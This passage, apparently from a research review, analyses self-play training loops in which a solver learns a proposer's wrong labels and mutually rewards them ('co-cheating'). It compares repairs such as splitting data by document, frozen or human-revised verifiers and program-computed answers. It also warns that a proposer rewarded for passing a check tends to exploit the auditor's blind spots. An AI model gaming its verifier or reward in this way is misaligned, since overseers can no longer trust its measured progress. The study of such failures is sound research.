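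Three rounds of the unmodified loop improved the smaller model's score by 1.6 points, while CrossFit improved it by 10.4. That is a surprisingly large difference to get from somewhat better labels and a few per cent fewer wrong rewards. The new reward may also have changed the kind or difficulty of the questions. Chen and colleagues report a single run of each loop at each size, so it's unclear how much of the gain would be replicated.

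### Replaying the same questions

A full run changes both the solver that gives feedback and the questions the proposer goes on to write. To separate the two, Chen and colleagues saved 3,000 questions with their labels and had different solvers answer them. Only the solver's training history varied:

| Solver that answers the saved questions | False agreement, smaller model | False agreement, larger model |
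|---|---|---|
| The main solver, as in the unmodified loop | 5.8% | 7.3% |
| A separate solver trained on the same documents | 6.4% | 8.7% |
| A separate solver trained on all the data | 5.8% | 6.9% |
| A separate solver, with questions split at random | 5.0% | 6.2% |
| A separate solver trained on the other group of documents | 0.4% | 0.1% |
| The same, with half as much training | 0.5% | 0.2% |

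Using a second solver made little difference when that solver had trained on labels from the same documents. Splitting the questions at random didn't help much either, because the solver could still have trained on a different question about the same article. False agreement nearly disappeared only when the program split the data by whole document. Extra training can't explain this, since halving it hardly changed the result.

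This is the best evidence for Chen and colleagues' account of how co-cheating develops, because the questions and labels were identical in every comparison.

The share of correct answers also rose, from 68.7% to 77.0% with the smaller model and from 71.7% to 86.8% with the larger one, so the solvers didn't repeat fewer wrong labels just because they answered badly and matched fewer labels of any kind. The fall in false agreement can't explain all of the larger model's gain. False agreement fell by 7.2 points, so even if all those answers became correct, another 7.9 points must have come from answers that had been wrong in some other way. Perhaps training on a document's wrong labels also makes a solver worse at other questions about it, but Chen and colleagues don't discuss this.

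CrossFit can't remove errors that both auxiliary solvers have before training, and they may share some because they start from the same base model. The groups can also overlap in content, as when the bridge article is in group A and an article about its railway line is in group B. And if the proposer regularly makes the same kind of mistake, such as giving the year work began as the year a structure opened, a solver can learn that mistake from group B, and the proposer can then be rewarded for it in group A.

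In the replay, these causes together produced false agreement of at most 0.4%, but they may matter more while the proposer is still learning. False agreement in the full CrossFit runs was 3.0% and 3.7%, possibly because a proposer that keeps adapting gradually finds errors the auxiliary solvers still share. Alternatively, the audit may have used the main solver's answers at the steps when only the solver was training. In that case, if the auxiliary solvers were as good as in the replay, the main solver's false agreement would have been about 5% with the smaller model and 6% with the larger one, not much better than in the unmodified loop. Auditing the main and auxiliary solvers separately would show which explanation is right.

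### Comparing questions with the evidence

Other systems put more effort into keeping bad questions out. In *Search Self-play*, the proposer starts from a known answer, such as a person's name, searches for facts, and writes a question that leads to that answer. The question enters training only if the solver, without searching, can recover the answer from the proposer's search results mixed with some unrelated documents.

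The test is essential there because the proposer's reward is one minus the solver's success rate, so without the test the proposer would get the maximum reward for an unanswerable question. But starting from a known answer doesn't guarantee a good question. A question about the Skerra ferries with the answer "Port Ellis" could pass the test even if boats also left from Marrick.

Tan and colleagues use a frozen copy of the starting model to do the checking and to discard questions it can answer from memory. This copy has never trained on self-made labels, so it can't have learned an error from the loop. In that respect it resembles CrossFit's auxiliary solvers, but the proposer's reward still depends on the current solver's answers.

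Tan and colleagues had an outside model, GLM-5, judge the quality of 10,000 questions from each of three set-ups. A question counted as invalid if it gave away its answer or the retrieved evidence didn't support it. The untrained model produced 28.7% invalid questions with an ordinary prompt and 15.8% with a prompt that made it build a chain of evidence first. After 20 iterations of training, the share was 6.4%.

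So a proposer can improve by an outside judge's standard while its own verifier stays frozen. Tan and colleagues include the verifier in every training run they compare, so it is unclear how much it contributed. GLM-5 may also have judged the trained model's questions more leniently, as judges sometimes do when answers become more convincing.

### Bringing in truth from outside

Labels are wrong less often when a program computes them. *Program-Verified Self-Evolution for Vision-Language Models* (Heakl, Choi and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to questions about images. The model first turns a picture into a structured record, such as a list of objects with their colours and positions, or a table of the values in a chart. Fixed programs then write questions from the record and calculate the answers. For example, a program answers "How many mugs are on the desk?" by counting the mugs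 in the record. The model also checks each fact the program used separately, with a yes or no.

In a study of 500 generated questions, human raters found 94% of these answers correct, compared with 76% of majority-vote labels and 82% of labels from a model acting as judge. Training on the computed answers raised the average score on ten benchmarks by 2.3 to 3.2 points, depending on model size, while the strongest competing method raised it by about 1 point or less. With the smallest model, the gain grew from 3.18 to 3.84 points over three rounds.

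The arithmetic is reliable, but the model writes the record. If the model lists two mugs and misses a third, a check of each listed mug may find nothing wrong, and the program will still count two. The method is also limited to questions that somebody has written a template for.

Another option is to get true answers for some problems. The masking experiment showed that wrong majority labels helped cause training to collapse, but giving true labels to a random 20% of problems didn't prevent it. Wang and colleagues therefore try to choose the 20% for which true labels would help most. A small classifier estimates how likely each majority label is to be right, using the model's answers, their lengths and the model's internal activity. The program keeps the most reliable labels, giving less weight to the more doubtful among them. For the remaining problems, a second classifier estimates how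 many of the minority answers are right, which determines how far the wrong label would push training in the wrong direction. The program requests true answers for the problems with the highest estimates and drops the others. Both classifiers keep learning from the true answers.

This method consistently beat training on majority labels alone and closed much of the gap to training on true labels. But the mathematics problems in these experiments already had answers, so getting a true label meant looking it up. In a loop the size of Chen and colleagues' runs, 20% would be 320 questions a round, and someone might have to repeat a search through several documents for each one. The classifiers would also need changes, since Dr. Zero takes its labels from the proposer, not from a vote.

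If an audit finds many wrong labels but the solver seldom repeats them, the feedback is probably not the main problem, and better labels or better questions should help most. If false agreement is rising among questions from the same documents, the replay results support separating the documents first. CrossFit also had slightly less overhead than verification. A version with half the auxiliary training added 36% to 40% overhead to the unmodified loop, compared with about 90% for verification. A loop like R-Zero has no documents to separate, so true answers from outside the loop are a more promising repair.

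### Freezing the verifier or letting it adapt

A frozen verifier can't learn the loop's errors, and it applies the same standard in every round. But as the solver changes, it may produce answers that the verifier was never good at judging.

*Verifine* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reports an example from training a model to explain driving decisions. A judge scores each explanation against the video, and the score serves as the reward. In the first round, the judge's scores had a correlation of 0.72 with human scores, where 1 is a perfect correlation and 0 is none. On harder cases collected later, the correlation was 0.07. After people helped revise the judge, the correlation on those cases rose to 0.74.

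They don't revise the judge on a fixed schedule. After each update, a separate evaluator compares the driving model's output with human-written references on a fixed set of 2,134 examples. If $\Delta R$ is the change in the judge's scores and $\Delta P$ is the change in the separate evaluator's scores, the program tracks

$$G = |\Delta R - \Delta P|$$

If the judge's scores rise by 5 points and the evaluator's by only 1, then $G$ is 4. A large $G$, or a stretch without progress, triggers a revision. People then score some recent outputs, and an AI agent rewrites the judge's scoring criteria to match those scores more closely. If the agent and the people still disagree, the people can correct either the criteria or their own scores.

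In *CAFE*, Liu, Jin and colleagues (2026) argue for adaptation in search agents. Their agent can pause mid-search to ask a critic for advice. When only the agent was trained, its score on one set of multi-step questions peaked at 84.2 and ended at 83.6. The score reached 86.6 when the agent and critic took turns training. In the last three of five iterations, each version of the agent did best with the critic from the same iteration, which suggests that the critic was adapting to the agent's current mistakes.

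These results conflict less with freezing a verifier of self-made labels than they seem to. Liu and colleagues' critic gives advice, while the agent's basic reward comes from known correct answers. A critic that adopted the agent's errors would give bad advice, but it couldn't make a wrong answer count as right. Zhou and colleagues' judge sets the reward, but it adapts to new human scores. Neither experiment tests a verifier that trains on the loop's own labels, which could learn "1887" from them. In J-Zero, where the judge trained on self-made labels, most of the improvement came without that training.

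The source of the verifier's new information therefore matters most. A frozen verifier is safer when no outside information is available, at least for short runs like Tan and colleagues'. For longer runs, occasional human checks can show when the verifier has stopped working.

### Keeping one auditor out of the training

If an audit finds wrong labels, having the auditor remove them before training may improve the loop, but the auditor can then no longer measure how well the loop is doing.

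Suppose 800 of 1,000 labels are right, and the auditor accepts 95% of the right labels and 20% of the wrong ones. It accepts 760 right labels and 40 wrong ones, so the share of wrong labels falls from 20% to 5%. If the same auditor rechecks the 800 labels it accepted, and its verdicts are consistent, it will find no errors. Multi-sample verification had the same limitation. Every label that entered training had passed it, so only an auditor outside the loop could show that a quarter of the smaller model's labels were still wrong.

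The problem gets worse if training rewards the proposer for passing the check, because the proposer will tend to repeat the misreadings that the auditor misses.

A second auditor can solve this if its verdicts never affect the training. Suppose it has the same error rates as the first but makes independent mistakes. Of the 800 labels that passed, it would accept 722 of the correct ones and 8 of the wrong ones, or 91.25% in total. Correcting for its known error rates gives (91.25 − 20) / (95 − 20), or 95%, which is the true share of correct labels. But if the second auditor has the same blind spots as the first, it will accept all 40 wrong labels, raising the total to 95.25%, and the same correction will give slightly over 100%. The second auditor should therefore differ from the first as much as possible. For example, it could come from another developer, search for fresh evidence, or be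 a person.

An audit of a few hundred randomly chosen labels per round is enough to reveal a large change. The labels that Wang and colleagues' method would select can't serve as this sample, because they are chosen for being suspect and would make the loop look worse than it is.

Withholding an auditor from training also means leaving known errors alone, which is harder. If researchers correct each wrong label the auditor finds, its verdicts influence the training. They can still use its overall results to choose a general repair, such as separating the documents. But even that makes the auditor less independent, because someone who tries ten repairs and keeps the one with the best audit result will probably favour one that benefits from the auditor's mistakes. A fresh sample doesn't fully solve this, since the auditor would make the same kinds of mistakes on it. The final comparison needs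 a different auditor or a human check.

Zhou and colleagues use the same evaluator to help decide when to revise the judge and to produce the final scores. The final scores come from 2,772 other examples, however, and the evaluator's scores aren't used as rewards in the main runs. Three rounds of training improved the driving model by 11.1 points out of 100 when scored by this evaluator, and by 15.1 points when scored by the final version of the judge that had supplied the rewards. Zhou and colleagues attribute the difference to the judge giving credit for safe decisions that differ from the recorded one. That may be right, but training a model on a judge's rewards would also raise its scores from that judge.
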